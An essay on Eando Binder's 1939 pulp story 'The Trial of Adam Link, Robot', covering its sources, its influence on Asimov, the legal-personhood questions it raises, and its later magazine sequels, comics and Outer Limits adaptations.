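# Eando Binder's "The Trial of Adam Link, Robot" (1939) and a robot's claim to legal personhood

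## The first Adam Link story and the robots before it

"The Trial of Adam Link, Robot" is a science fiction story that the American magazine *Amazing Stories* published in July 1939 under the name Eando Binder. Adam Link, a metal robot who can think and speak, stands trial for the murder of the scientist who built him. People remember the story for bringing a machine's claim to rights before a court, which hardly any fiction had done by then. It is the second of ten stories about him. The first, "I, Robot" (January 1939), includes the scientist's death and helped inspire the young Isaac Asimov to write the robot stories that later overshadowed Binder's.

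### Binder and Palmer's magazine

"Eando" stands for "E and O", the brothers Earl and Otto Binder. According to SF Encyclopedia's *Binder, Eando*, Earl stopped writing around 1934 and Otto kept the joint signature, so the Adam Link stories are Otto's work alone. Earl, who was seven years older, had a job inspecting machine parts and acted as his brother's agent. Otto sold about 130 stories in roughly ten years and later became the main writer of the Captain Marvel comics.

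*Amazing Stories* was a pulp, a cheap fiction magazine printed on rough paper. Its advertisers sold false teeth by mail and home courses in radio repair. Hugo Gernsback founded it in 1926 as the first magazine devoted entirely to science fiction. In 1938 the Chicago publisher Ziff-Davis bought it and put Raymond A. Palmer, a young writer and fan, in charge.

Palmer wanted feeling more than ideas. In his March 1939 editorial he complained about manuscripts that amounted to a "glorified Cook's tour" of the eighteenth dimension, and about a hero who saves the world without mattering to anyone: "He might have been a robot for all the reader cares". Two months earlier he had printed "I, Robot", a story that depends on the reader caring about a robot.

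His readers had mixed opinions of the new regime. Willy Ley, the German rocket writer, wrote to him in the same issue that the first Ziff-Davis issues had been hard to distinguish from *Horror Tales*, though he thought the magazine was improving. Donn Brazier of Milwaukee called its rebirth phenomenal but complained that the characters acted mostly out of revenge, greed or lust for power.

### Robots before Adam Link

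The word "robot", from a Czech word for forced labour, was less than twenty years old in 1939. The Czech playwright Karel Čapek had introduced it in *R.U.R.* (1920). His robots are artificial workers made of synthetic flesh rather than metal, and they rise up against the people who made them.

American pulp writers kept the artificial being as a menace but mostly made it of steel instead of flesh. *Hugo's Robots*, a survey of the robot stories in Gernsback's magazines, gives a fair idea of what these stories were like. In John Scott Campbell's "The Infinite Brain" (1930), a machine with a dead inventor's memories builds itself an army and destroys New York. In Norman J. Bonney's "The Man Who Laughs", from the same year, a timid scientist forces an industrialist at gunpoint to press the buttons on a robot, which then kills the industrialist. Bonney's robot is only a weapon, and the survey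 points out that the scientist could have used the gun instead. Nobody would think of putting the robot on trial, because the guilt belongs to the man who arranged the killing.

Anthony Pelcher's "The Soulless Entity" (1931) comes much closer to Binder. Someone murders an inventor, and the police blame his robot. A friend of the dead man refuses to believe it and tracks down the real killer, a confidence man, who goes to the electric chair. *Hugo's Robots* presents this as the inspiration for Adam Link's trial. Binder may well have read it, since both stories involve a dead inventor and a robot hastily accused of killing him. But the survey offers no evidence of a connection, and it dates the trial story to 1940, while the contents list in The Online Books Page's *Amazing Stories* puts it in July 1939. Pelcher also clears his robot by producing a human culprit, which Binder does not do.

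In *The Complete Robot*, a 1982 collection of his own stories, Isaac Asimov sorted the robot fiction he read in his teens into two classes. He called the first "Robot-as-Menace". These stories were full of clanking and forbidden knowledge, and he says he soon couldn't stand them. The second and much smaller class was "Robot-as-Pathos", in which cruel humans mistreated lovable robots. Two stories of the second kind impressed him in late 1938. One was Lester del Rey's "Helen O'Loy", about a robot who makes a perfectly loyal wife, and the other was Binder's "I, Robot".

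Binder did not invent the sympathetic robot, though people sometimes credit him with it. A Strange Horizons review of the 1979 anthology that reprinted "I, Robot" lists several earlier examples, including Binder's own "The Robot Aliens" (1935).

### "I, Robot", January 1939

Adam tells the story himself, in a written confession. His builder, Dr. Charles Link, is a recluse who lives on the income from an old invention and puts the robot together in his basement. The blogger James Wallace Harris (2018), who reread the story with an eye to its technology, notes that Adam has eyes like television cameras that see in shades of blue, microphones for ears, and a brain of "iridium-sponge" cells with a perfect memory. Binder never explains how a metal sponge could think, and he doesn't imagine anything like a computer program. Harris observes that Binder seems to have assumed a mind with senses would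 fill itself by learning.

Link therefore has to bring his robot up, and over some weeks he teaches it to walk, talk and behave in company. When he judges its education complete, he names it Adam Link. The housekeeper glimpses the robot and is horrified. Link's dog becomes devoted to it. Adam declares that he wants to serve any human master who will have him.

Then a heavy object accidentally falls on Dr. Link and kills him. Adam has no part in it, but the housekeeper assumes that the robot has murdered its maker. She calls in armed men, who set out to hunt Adam down and destroy him. He tries to explain, but they will not listen, and during the hunt they accidentally kill the dog. Their refusal to listen and the dog's death provoke Adam into striking back.

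Adam returns to the house and finds a copy of *Frankenstein* that Dr. Link had carefully hidden from him. Mary Shelley's 1818 novel is about a scientist whose creature turns on him, and Adam begins to understand why everyone who meets him expects a killer. He is strong enough to fight on, but he decides that getting a hearing is not worth the several deaths it would take. He writes his account and prepares to switch himself off.

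Later summaries rearrange these events. In Robohub's *The original "I, Robot" had a Frankenstein complex* (2022), Robin Murphy, a professor of computer science who works on robots, has Adam discover the novel in jail, after the police have killed the dog. *The Trial of Robot A-1*, an essay on a rival courtroom story, also appears to have Adam writing from captivity. In the January story, nobody has arrested him. He is in his dead maker's house, about to end his own existence, and no official has questioned him.

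### What readers made of it

Palmer had his readers vote on each issue, and he published the January results in March. "I, Robot" came second of seven, behind "Battle in the Dawn", a caveman adventure by Manly Wade Wellman. Ley ranked the two in the same order and found the rest "more or less readable". Binder's ending left little room for a sequel, but the votes may have contributed to Adam's return in July.

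In his letter, Brazier said he liked the story best in the issue, but he thought Binder had misjudged *Frankenstein* and wondered whether he had read the book or only seen the film. He pointed out that nothing in the novel requires an artificial man to turn against humanity, since the creature is gentle and loving "until cruel man embittered him".

Brazier was right about the novel, and his point changes how one reads Adam's discovery. Adam finds in the book the source of a prejudice against him, but he could also have recognized his own life in it. Shelley's creature too learns to speak, means well, and meets with horror from nearly everyone who sees him. The creature then takes revenge by murdering the people his maker loves, whereas Adam gives up the fight because people would die in it.

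Later critics have been harder on the story. Strange Horizons agrees with Damon Knight, a writer and critic of the next generation, who called it "a clumsy pastiche of *Frankenstein*", and adds that Adam narrates with human habits of thought that nothing in his construction explains. This seems fair as a judgement of the prose. But the human voice is also Binder's main argument, because a reader who has spent a whole story inside Adam's head has already half accepted that he has a mind.

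### Asimov's debt

Asimov began his first robot story on June 10, 1939, when he was nineteen and a student at Columbia. He gives that date in *The Complete Robot*, where he remarks that he keeps meticulous records. The story, "Robbie", is about a little girl and her robot nurse, and he says he intended it to belong with the stories of pathos. In a note for the 1979 reprint of "I, Robot", he acknowledged his debt more directly, writing that he had begun "Robbie" two months after reading Binder. The two accounts do not quite fit, because he recalled that "I, Robot" was on the newsstands in late 1938. Either he read it late or the "two months" is imprecise, and the recorded date of June 10 is safer to rely on.

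In both accounts Asimov names the first Adam Link story but doesn't mention the trial. He could easily have known it. He had described himself in the March issue of *Amazing Stories* as a steady reader since 1929, and the July issue may already have been on sale by June 10, since pulps were dated ahead. *Hugo's Robots* credits the trial with inspiring his robot murder mysteries of the 1950s, but he doesn't say so in either account.

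Asimov soon altered what he took from Binder. He recalls that while writing "Robbie" he began to see robots as industrial products, made by matter-of-fact engineers who would build in safety features. By 1942 these had become his Three Laws of Robotics, which forbid a robot to harm a human being and then require it to obey orders and to protect itself, in that order of priority. Asimov called the fear that intelligent machines will turn on their makers the "Frankenstein complex", a phrase Murphy reads as a response to Binder. Asimov's characters answer that fear with a guarantee from the manufacturer. Adam Link can offer no such guarantee, because nothing in his iridium brain prevents him from killing. People can only judge him by what he has done and what he says about it.

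Martin Greenberg of Gnome Press also used the title *I, Robot* in 1950, for a collection of nine of Asimov's robot stories. The SF Encyclopedia describes this as Asimov's acknowledgement of Binder's pioneering work, but Asimov remembered objecting that a well-known story already had the name, and Greenberg dismissing the objection. Frederik Pohl, then Asimov's agent, said he had written Binder's title into the contract as a placeholder and nobody changed it. Pohl believed that Binder had adapted it from Robert Graves's novel *I, Claudius*.

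### What was left for a court

After Adam's confession, the cause of the death is still disputed, and the law may not be able to accuse the suspect. The law distinguishes legal persons from property. A legal person is anyone or anything that the law treats as able to hold rights and duties of its own, such as a company, which can own a warehouse, sign a lease and be sued by its creditors. Property, such as a typewriter, is a thing that someone owns and may sell or destroy, and it has no rights of its own.

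If Adam is property, he cannot commit murder or be tried for it, and whoever inherits Dr. Link's belongings may keep him or scrap him. If he is a legal person, he can be guilty of murder, but he can also be innocent, and the men who hunted him can be held responsible for doing so. The housekeeper and her posse accuse him of a crime that only a person can commit, but they set out to destroy him without a hearing, as if he were a dangerous machine.

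Proof is another difficulty. The case against Adam rests on what the housekeeper assumed. His own account is the obvious reply, but a court would first have to decide whether a robot's written statement is testimony or only the output of a device found at the scene. Binder was also thinking about courtroom proof that year. In his "Trapped by Telepathy", in the March 1939 issue, a lie detector exposes a criminal's thoughts. He told readers that he wrote it because he wanted to see this done in courtrooms, where it would bring convictions instead of acquittals. Such a device might have supported Adam's account, if it worked on an iridium brain.

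Oscar J. Friend also addressed this awkward starting point in "Robot A-1," which *Startling Stories* published in July 1939, the same month as Adam Link's trial. The story opens with a robot who wants to act as his own lawyer, and the prosecutor objects. According to *The Trial of Robot A-1*, the robot replies that if he may not represent himself, the court has decided whether he is a legal entity before hearing any argument on it. The judge lets him proceed.

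## The trial in the July 1939 story

Friend's story opens with its robot already in court. Binder first had to get Adam there, so he undid the ending of "I, Robot", where Adam prepares to switch himself off because he expects nobody to give him a trial. In the July story, Adam is tried before a jury on a charge of killing Dr. Link. Thomas remarks in *Adam Link in the Comics* that the court tries him like a man though he is a machine.

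### Getting a machine into the dock

Adam had little reason to expect a trial. In *Like a Mirror Held Before Me*, a review of the novel that Binder later made from the stories, James Nicoll (2017) gives the robot little chance of winning a trial and poor odds of surviving long enough to have one. Nicoll writes, "He is, after all, only a machine." TV Tropes, a website where fans catalogue the devices of fiction, also calls the trial a "dicey proposition" because the defendant isn't human. When a boiler explodes and kills an engineer, the owner repairs or scraps it, and nobody charges it with a crime. By charging Adam, the authorities treat him as someone who could have meant to kill.

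Adam has an ally in Dr. Link's nephew Tom, whom the television writers later replaced with a niece. If Dr. Link left no closer family, Tom is probably his heir, and a ruling that Adam is property would end the murder case and make Tom Adam's owner. Adam's safety would then depend on Tom's continued goodwill.

The press seems to matter less in print than on screen. According to Knowledge's *I, Robot (1964 The Outer Limits)*, an encyclopedia article on the first television version, the scriptwriter invented Adam's defence lawyer and gave a leading part to a newspaperman who is unnamed in Binder's story and appears only in passing. The contest between a veteran attorney and a hostile court, with a reporter looking on, comes from the 1964 version.

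### What Adam argues

Adam speaks for himself. In *Science Fiction Roundup*, a blogger's review of the series, Perez (2009) describes him arguing in court "for his sentience and status as a living being". Perez compares the scene to "The Measure of a Man", a *Star Trek* episode from fifty years later in which a hearing decides whether an android officer may refuse to let a scientist take him apart.

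Sentience, the capacity to feel and be aware, is the stronger half of this plea. The court can see that Adam follows the proceedings, remembers what happened and answers questions, but it can't observe whether he feels anything. A sceptic could always reply that a clever enough device would say the same things without being sentient, and Adam has no way to prove that he is more than that. Human witnesses couldn't prove their own sentience either, but no one asks them to.

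Adam's claim to be alive is weaker, since he doesn't eat or grow. It also isn't obvious that proving it would help him, because legal personhood doesn't depend on biology. An oak is alive but belongs to whoever owns the field, and a company can sue even though it isn't alive.

Neither half of the plea concerns how Dr. Link died. Sentience may even hurt Adam's case, because only something with a mind can be guilty of murder. A lawyer who cared only about beating the charge would tell the jury that the defendant is an appliance, that appliances have no intentions, and that the state has brought the wrong kind of case. Adam gives up that defence when he insists he has a mind. Winning that way would have done him little good anyway, since the men who hunted him in January already thought he was an appliance and were trying to destroy him.

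The case against Adam isn't all prejudice. A juror could believe the whole account of the accident and still not want him living nearby. Nicoll puts Adam's weight at 500 pounds and calls him "unstoppable", and TV Tropes finds no particular reason for Dr. Link to have made him so strong. Perez argues that Binder keeps undercutting the reader's sympathy by having Adam do something "shockingly savage" just when the humans look hysterical for fearing a robot, which shows what a machine of his strength could do. Perez adds that Adam is capable of murder and several times considers it as a way to keep his freedom.

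That juror would be thinking about what Adam might do rather than the killing he is charged with. Still, a jury would want to know about his character, and his upbringing is his best answer. TV Tropes reads the whole series as an answer to how Frankenstein's creature might have turned out with a loving and responsible father. This is a good defence, but the person who could have testified to that upbringing is the man Adam is accused of killing.

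### The child and the car

A rescue, rather than the argument at the trial, changes people's minds about Adam. According to TV Tropes, he is close to being condemned when he risks his life to save a little girl from an oncoming car, and the rescue vindicates him in his accusers' eyes. Thomas doesn't describe the incident, but he writes that the case goes against Adam and that he redeems himself, and future robots with him, by "an act of true humanity".

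The rescue is no evidence about Dr. Link's death, since a murderer might also save a child. But it is relevant to the fear that Perez describes. The strength that makes Adam frightening also lets him get between a girl and a car, and he does so at some risk to himself.

Adam's rescue is also stronger evidence of personhood than the same act by one of Asimov's robots would be. Asimov's robots have built-in laws that would compel them to act, so a rescue would prove only that they were built correctly. If Adam steps in front of a car, he does so because he decided to. In his speech about sentience, he could only ask the jury to trust that he was capable of such a decision.

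Two readers saw a problem with Adam's self-sacrifice. They were commenting on *Is Otto Binder and Joe Orlando’s “I, Robot” a Protest Novel?*, Brian Cremins's essay at The Hooded Utilitarian about the 1955 comic of the first story. One complained that the robot is so noble that outsiders seem to earn sympathy only by being "a paragon of self-sacrifice". The other noted that Adam's readiness to switch himself off affirms his humanity but also conveniently ensures that he will never benefit from it.

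The objection they raised about the mob scene applies at least as well to the rescue. A human defendant is entitled to a fair verdict even if he is too cowardly to have attempted such a rescue. Adam pleads that he has a mind, which would be a reason to give rights to any robot like him, brave or not. The rescue shows that he is good, and people who accept him for that reason have committed themselves to very little about other robots. The rescue works better as fiction than the plea does, which is presumably why Binder included it.

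### Guilty or free

Accounts of the ending contradict each other. Knowledge describes Adam as "vindicated and set free". According to *The Trial of Robot A-1*, the jury convicts him, and the story ends with him accepting deactivation and wondering whether people will remember him as a monster or a man. He is rescued from death row only at the beginning of the third story, "Adam Link in Business", which *Amazing Stories* published in January 1940.

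In all four accounts, Adam is innocent and is free in the later stories. In three of them, the trial goes badly for him. That agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because *The Trial of Robot A-1* and Thomas's piece on the comics come from the same website and are effectively one source.

The story still more likely ends with Adam's conviction. The encyclopedia article is about a television episode and mentions Binder's ending only to contrast it with the episode's guilty verdict. TV Tropes refers to chapters and to "the end of the book", so its contributors seem to have worked from the 1965 novel. A novel that joins the stories would put the release right after the verdict, and a reader could easily remember a single trial that ended in freedom. The account with the conviction is also the only one that specifies where the second story ends and the third begins. A conviction would also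 fit Binder's habits, since he had already ended one story with Adam resigned to extinction and then brought him back.

If the jury did convict Adam, it gave him part of what he asked for. A murder conviction normally requires a defendant who could form an intention, so the jurors had to credit him with a mind to find him guilty. But the punishment is deactivation, a term used for machines, so it's unclear whether the state is about to execute him or dispose of him.

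An acquittal would have left Adam's status just as vague. It would have meant that the state had failed to prove he killed Dr. Link, but it would not have settled whether he could own a coat or whether Tom owned him. A criminal court would have addressed the question of personhood only incidentally, whatever its verdict. Adam's last thought, at least in the version with the conviction, is about monsters and men and leaves out "machine", the word his enemies would have used first.

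### "Robot A-1"

Friend's robot trial story got its magazine's cover that July, while Binder's did not. Author Wars' catalogue entry *Startling Stories, July 1939* records that the cover illustrates "Robot A-1", and its entry *Amazing Stories, July 1939* records that the cover went to "Secret of the Pyramid". Friend was a sub-editor at *Startling Stories*. *The Trial of Robot A-1* doubts that the timing was a coincidence and suggests that he was prompted by Binder's January story, or that he knew Binder and heard about the sequel from him. Either is possible, but the only evidence is the dates.

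A-1 is charged with knowingly building the Tri-octopus, a machine with eight metal tentacles and three iron-shod feet, and setting it to kill seven people in the subway. He admits to having worked on it but denies using it to kill anyone. A blurb from the time describes a metal man on trial for his life, "But the State Claimed He Didn't Have One!" The joke accurately describes the prosecution's problem, because accusing A-1 of acting "knowingly" implies that he has a mind. The prosecutor objects to the robot acting as counsel, but the prosecution's first witness is the robot.

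On the stand, A-1 testifies that a Dr. David Forsythe created him only months earlier and let him go in return for his work on the Tri-octopus. As part of the bargain, Forsythe got him papers and a Social Security number. The number was a topical detail, since the government had been issuing them for less than three years. It was also a shrewd one, because it means one branch of the state has already enrolled A-1 as a worker while another disputes that he exists in law.

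Robert Chadlow, a mechanical engineer, testifies that he installed the robot's controls and that a Professor John Maynard, who also worked on the robot, has since left on a trip to the Orient. Marie Lemar, who was in the subway, describes the attack. Her evidence helps the defence because she saw A-1 apparently try to talk to the Tri-octopus in some machine language, tear off several of its arms and throw it in front of a train. A-1 then accuses Forsythe of the killings.

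The court adjourns for lunch and never rules. A gigantic Tri-octopus walks into the city, crushing buildings and people. A-1 fetches a ray weapon from Forsythe's laboratory and dissolves the monster piece by piece. Forsythe, who has been riding inside it, falls to his death, and a falling section of the monster flattens A-1. Two men open the robot's head and find a broken container of serum with the remains of a human brain, apparently that of Professor Maynard, who had never gone to the Orient.

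*The Trial of Robot A-1* rightly calls this cheating. A-1's intelligence, skill in argument and courage had been evidence of what a machine can be, but now they are evidence of what Professor Maynard was like. The law has no difficulty with a man whose brain someone has stolen and put in a metal body, because he is the victim of a terrible crime and had rights all along. A-1 seems not to know who he was, since he gives his age in months. This raises the question of whether a man who has lost his past is still the same man, but that question is about Maynard rather than robots.

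A-1 opens by arguing that a court that refuses to hear him has already decided what he is. That argument still holds after the twist, since it would be true even if his skull were full of gears, but Friend doesn't trust it to sustain the story. In Binder's story, by contrast, Adam's brain is entirely metal, so a reader who thinks the jury wronged him has to accept that a machine can be wronged.

### Masters, slaves and citizens

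A-1 works to buy his freedom from the man who made him and receives papers proving it. American readers already knew such stories about enslaved people. In *The American Robot*, a cultural history that begins in the eighteenth century, Abnet (2020) argues that robots in American culture have reinforced social and economic inequality and fed fantasies of domination. Adam Link belongs in the book's second part, "Masters and Slaves", which covers 1910 to 1945.

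The historian Michael Kramer summarizes Abnet's argument in a review, *Robotic History*. Abnet finds two nearly opposite figures, the "mechanized human", a worker or citizen reduced to a machine, and the "humanized robot", a machine with something like a personality. He thinks both have mostly been the work of middle- and upper-class white men, and he describes the robot as "a slavery fantasy" that consoled those men for their lack of control over themselves, other people and industrial life. People have also justified restricting others' rights by calling them machinelike.

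Adam fits a fantasy of mastery rather well in the January story, where he has a man's mind and wants only a human master to serve. He fits it less well in July, when he argues in court for his own standing. A servant who does this is strange in such a fantasy, unless the reader's pleasure comes from granting him what he asks for. The rescue of the child might support that suspicion, since Adam wins people over by being useful and brave on their behalf.

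Binder later discussed race in connection with another of his stories, "The Teacher from Mars" (1941), in which human pupils torment a Martian. In a 1949 anthology, quoted in Cremins's essay for The Hooded Utilitarian, he called the Martian a symbol of "reasonless antagonism between 'races'", but added that the moral was incidental and that he had only been after human interest. His biographer, Bill Schelly, answers that the sentiment is there whatever Binder intended. The same could be said of Adam's story, in which an armed party sets out to destroy an accused outsider before any court can hear him. Such parties were familiar in the United States of the 1930s, and their victims were very often Black.

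Kramer objects that Abnet's categories of race, gender and class hardly change over two centuries, so a reader can predict what Abnet will find in any given robot. He doesn't think Abnet is wrong, but he wishes the book had spent longer on robots as symbols of dissent. His criticism is of the book as a whole, but Binder is a useful test of it. Otto Binder was white and male, as Abnet's account predicts, but not obviously privileged. The SF Encyclopedia notes that his brother Earl was born in Austria-Hungary and came to America in 1910, the year before Otto was born in a Michigan town. Cremins believes that Otto saw writing as a way into the middle class.

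Given his family background, Binder may have had immigrants in mind as much as slaves. Adam arrives knowing nothing, learns the language and manners, and studies to take his place in society, but the neighbours judge him by his appearance. In the 1965 text of the first story, Adam himself describes this in terms of citizenship: "Adam Link, American citizen? No, it was Adam Link, Frankenstein monster."

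## Adam Link after the trial: later stories, comics and television

If the jury did convict Adam, Binder had to save him again six months later, in "Adam Link in Business" (January 1940). *The Trial of Robot A-1* places a rescue from death row at the start of that story, while Thomas says it begins with Adam using logic to work out a chemical formula. In both accounts Adam is free to start a career, but his freedom doesn't establish that he is a legal person. A state might decide not to destroy a machine for many reasons and still not give it the right to a bank account.

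Binder published seven more Adam Link stories by April 1942. In the early ones, he keeps returning to what a robot must do before people will accept him, but he mostly drops the question after July 1940.

### Earning a place

The formula gets Adam started in the business of helping scientists. He makes a fortune and spends part of it on rebuilding slums.

If Adam is property, that fortune belongs to his owner, just as the coins in a vending machine belong to the machine's owner. American slaveholders relied on the same principle when they took the wages of enslaved people they hired out. But Adam decides how to spend the money he earns, and apparently nobody stops him. His customers have begun to treat him as a person before any court has ruled that he is one.

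Most of the business story is about Kay Temple, a human woman. She and Adam love each other. In the next story, "Adam Link's Vengeance" (February 1940), he instead builds a robot companion, Eve, with the help of a Dr. Hilory. The authorities could have treated a single robot as a freak and left him alone as a favour, but once Eve exists, any number of robots could follow.

Hilory turns out to be a villain who has made a device that lets him control Eve's body. Adam has to stop him without destroying her. In the first two stories, people blamed Adam for a death he hadn't caused. Hilory's device creates a harder case, because a robot's body could commit a crime without her mind taking part, and a witness couldn't tell the difference.

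Eve is the suspect in "Adam Link, Robot Detective" (May 1940). Thomas says the charge is bank robbery, while other summaries say someone frames her for three murders. To clear her, Adam uses Hilory's discoveries to turn himself into a living man and goes undercover. Even after his own trial, he evidently doubts that people will listen to a robot.

In "Adam Link, Champion Athlete" (July 1940), Adam competes in sports to show that he deserves to be called a human being. Sport is an odd choice of proof, since a motorcycle can outrun any sprinter and nobody thinks it's human. Adam could perhaps have shown that he plays fair, but winning would only confirm the strength everyone already knew he had. He eventually gives up, having decided that robots are not ready for the vote.

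By then Adam has argued for himself in court, run a business and solved a crime, so it's hard to see what he still lacks. Opponents of votes for women and for Black Americans had also talked about readiness, usually without saying what would count as ready. A better reason for caution would have been that Adam knows how to build robots, and if robots could vote, he could win an election by building enough of them.

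### Who controls a robot, and who owns its ideas

The roboticist Robin Murphy thinks these stories deserve another look. In *The original "I, Robot" featured a murderous robot and the Frankenstein complex* (*Science Robotics*, 2022), Murphy finds issues of trust, control, weapons and intellectual property in them. In a summary on Robohub, Murphy also credits Binder with foreseeing two problems that Asimov and other early writers did not: what form of control over robots is appropriate, and whether a robot can own intellectual property.

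The business story illustrates the ownership problem. When a chemist works out a formula with a slide rule, the formula belongs to the chemist. If Adam is only a tool like the slide rule, it isn't clear who owns a formula he works out, because nobody was using him. Dr. Link's heir might own Adam but didn't come up with the formula. Adam can avoid this problem by working as a paid consultant and letting the client keep the result, but somebody still has to own the fee. Asimov wrote about a robot with his own earnings in "The Bicentennial Man" (1976), thirty-six years after Binder's business story.

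Murphy's claim about control is fairer to Asimov if read as a claim about "appropriate" control, because Asimov's Three Laws are themselves a scheme for controlling robots. Asimov's engineers assume they may write laws into a robot's brain. In Binder's series, Dr. Link brings Adam up and then trusts him, the armed men try to destroy him, and Hilory takes control of Eve from outside. Hilory, the villain, has the most complete control. A device for overriding a dangerous robot would also let a dangerous person override a harmless one. Dr. Link's method has a weakness too, because the neighbours could not check how well he had brought Adam up.

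### Adventure takes over

In "Adam Link Fights a War" (December 1940), Adam and a squad of robots face tanks crossing the Mexican border. Thomas identifies the invaders as Japanese and notes that the issue would have gone on sale about a year before Pearl Harbor. Perez names the enemy as the Sirius Confederation, which sounds more like the alien invaders of the final story.

Perez considers this the worst story in the series and regrets the wasted opportunity. Adam is a pacifist, and the story could have asked when a pacifist may kill. It could also have given him a better argument for the vote than winning races, since veterans have often claimed that a country which asks them to die for it owes them a say in how it is run. But people might as easily have seen fighting robots as military equipment, which has no claim to a vote.

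In the next story, Adam and Eve travel back in time to find out whether the Norse god Thor was a robot. In the one after that, Adam builds a utopian city for humans, whose imperfections ruin it. This reverses the old theme, since the robot sets the test and the humans fail it. In "Adam Link Saves the World" (April 1942), he and Eve sneak aboard an alien ship and defeat an invasion. The public never hears about it, so the victory does nothing for Adam's standing, whereas his rescue of the little girl in 1939 changed minds because people knew what he had done.

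TV Tropes describes Adam in these years as trying to win people's trust "with limited success". Perez blames the series' decline on Otto Binder writing without his brother, but that can't be right, because Otto also wrote the first two stories alone. Perez also suspects that Palmer, the editor, was responsible, which is more plausible. Thomas offers the simpler explanation that pulp writers made their living by getting as many stories as they could out of a successful series.

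### The 1965 novel

Binder reworked the stories into *Adam Link, Robot*, a fifty-cent paperback published in September 1965. It is a fix-up, a novel made by joining and revising stories first published separately. Author Wars' *Adam Link — Robot*, a catalogue record of the second printing, describes 21 chapters and an epilogue with no overt signs of a fix-up.

SF Encyclopedia lists the stories about the war, the trip to the past and the utopian city separately from the novel, though some descriptions say the novel contains all ten stories. Author Wars' record of the first printing shows that the contents begin with the first six stories in magazine order. The publisher's blurb, reproduced in Bookshare's *Adam Link, Robot*, describes a climactic struggle against an alien race. So the book seems to go straight from the athletic contests to the alien invasion, which makes Adam's search for acceptance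 look much more continuous than it was in the magazine.

Binder also changed the end of the first story. In his comments at The Hooded Utilitarian, Cremins points out that the Adam of 1965 doesn't try to switch himself off. He closes his eyes in front of a mob with clubs and guns and expects to die. This ending leads more easily into the trial, since Binder no longer has to undo a suicide and Adam doesn't abandon his case before anyone has heard it.

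The novel runs from Adam's creation to his citizenship. Its climax is the fight with the aliens, so he most likely receives citizenship as thanks for saving the planet. Binder would then have had to let the public find out about the invasion, which it never does in the magazine. If Adam does earn citizenship this way, the novel repeats the logic of the little girl and the car on a much larger scale. He would have to save the world to gain a status that most Americans have from birth and immigrants get by meeting a list of requirements.

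Citizenship gives Adam far more than an acquittal would have, since it's hard to see how anyone could own a citizen.

### The comics

Ten years before the paperback, EC Comics adapted the first three Adam Link stories in *Weird Science-Fantasy* 27 to 29 (January to June 1955), with art by Joe Orlando. Some accounts credit the scripts to Al Feldstein, EC's editor and main writer, while Thomas and Cremins credit Binder.

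The style of EC's Adam Link scripts doesn't establish whether Binder or Feldstein wrote them, because Binder deliberately imitated Feldstein's long captions when he wrote for EC, according to his biographer, Schelly. Binder was certainly working for the company, since he described his science fiction scripts for it in a 1952 letter. In the same letter, he said he had "no prima-donna qualms" about taking ideas from an editor. Cremins wonders whether Feldstein rewrote the ending of the first instalment. Most likely, Binder wrote the scripts and Feldstein edited them, perhaps heavily.

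In EC's changed ending, Adam begins to address the mob as "you" as it closes in, and Cremins argues that this puts the reader among the people with torches. One commenter replied that readers are already on Adam's side and will take "you" to mean somebody else. The commenter is probably right about most readers, because few people recognize themselves in such a plainly evil mob. But Adam also tells his pursuers that he has "the very feelings you are so sure I lack", so EC's readers see him plead his sentience one issue before the trial, when no judge or jury can answer him.

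EC then gave the trial its own instalment, as *Amazing Stories* had, and the later version in *Creepy* did the same. EC's schedule reduced the suspense somewhat, because readers who followed Adam into court in the March–April issue could see him in business by May–June, while the magazine's readers had waited from July to January.

Fans turned "Adam Link's Vengeance" into a comic in the early 1960s. Bill Spicer published it in the first two issues of his magazine, *Fantasy Illustrated*, with art by D. Bruce Berry, and it won an Alley Award for best fan comic strip. This version leaves out the trial and begins with the making of Eve.

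Binder and Orlando restarted the story in *Creepy*, a black-and-white horror magazine from Warren Publishing, which ran eight instalments between 1965 and 1967. The evidence for who wrote these is firmer. Edelman (2021), in *Let Otto Binder show you*, presents Binder's script for the third instalment, which turned up in a relative's collection, and notes that the printed comic cut Adam's opening journal entry heavily to fit. The cut is understandable, but Adam's case has always depended on letting him speak at length, and comics have little room for that.

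Thomas suggests that the paperback may have persuaded Warren to take the strip, but the first instalment is dated April 1965 and the paperback came out that September. A television episode from November 1964 is more likely to have prompted both.

Thomas also says that *Creepy* adapted eight of the ten original stories, but the titles suggest six. "Adam Link's Mate" and "Adam Link, Gangbuster" each seem to adapt half of a story, the first about Hilory and the second about the bank robbery, and there is no sign of the stories about the war or the utopian city. The strip ended in 1967 with "Champion Athlete", probably because Warren was short of money. If the strip followed the magazine version, it ended with Adam giving up on the vote and never showed him meeting an alien.

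### Two television trials

The American science fiction anthology series *The Outer Limits* adapted the first two stories twice, both times under the title "I, Robot". Robert C. Dennis wrote the 1964 version, which aired on November 14, and the revived series aired a remake on July 23, 1995. Leonard Nimoy plays a reporter in the 1964 version and the defence lawyer, Thurman Cutler, in the remake, which his son Adam Nimoy directed.

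| | July 1939 story | 1964 episode | 1995 episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge | Murder of Dr. Link | Wilful murder of Dr. Link | A hearing on whether Adam may stand trial for murder |
| What happened | An accident | An accident | Adam killed him |
| Defence | Adam pleads that he is sentient and alive | Adam was still learning, like a child | Self-defence |
| Decision | Probably guilty | Guilty | Adam may stand trial |
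| Rescue | Saves a girl from a car and survives | Saves a child from a truck and dies | Saves the prosecutor from a truck and dies |

When Binder's Adam argues in court, his arguing is itself evidence that he has a mind. The 1964 television version loses that evidence because his lawyer, Cutler, does the arguing while Adam sits apart. Testimony that Adam learned by trial and error and sometimes didn't know his own strength explains the incidents that make him look violent. It could also alarm a court, since it describes what people fear, a child with the strength of a machine.

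The role of *Frankenstein* also changes. In the January 1939 story, Dr. Link hides the book, and Adam learns from it why people fear him. In the 1964 episode, Adam has read it along with everything else in the library, and this does lasting damage to his defence when it comes out. It's poor evidence against him, because plenty of harmless people read murder stories. It also undermines any claim that Adam is a mere machine, since a novel could only corrupt someone who understood it.

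The judge finds Adam guilty. According to TV Tropes' *The Outer Limits 1995 S 1 E 19 I Robot*, which compares the two episodes, the court instead finds him to be just a machine and sentences him to dismantling. The court seems to have treated Adam as a person for the verdict and as a machine for the sentence, as Binder's jury did if it convicted him.

Outside the courthouse, Adam breaks free, throws a child out of the path of a truck and is smashed to pieces. Cutler remarks bitterly that "that terrible monster" won't harm anybody again. Binder's rescue came early enough to help Adam. Dennis moves it to after the verdict, so it can only show the audience that the court was wrong. This is better tragedy than Binder's version, but it also spares the people who now feel sorry for Adam from having to live near him.

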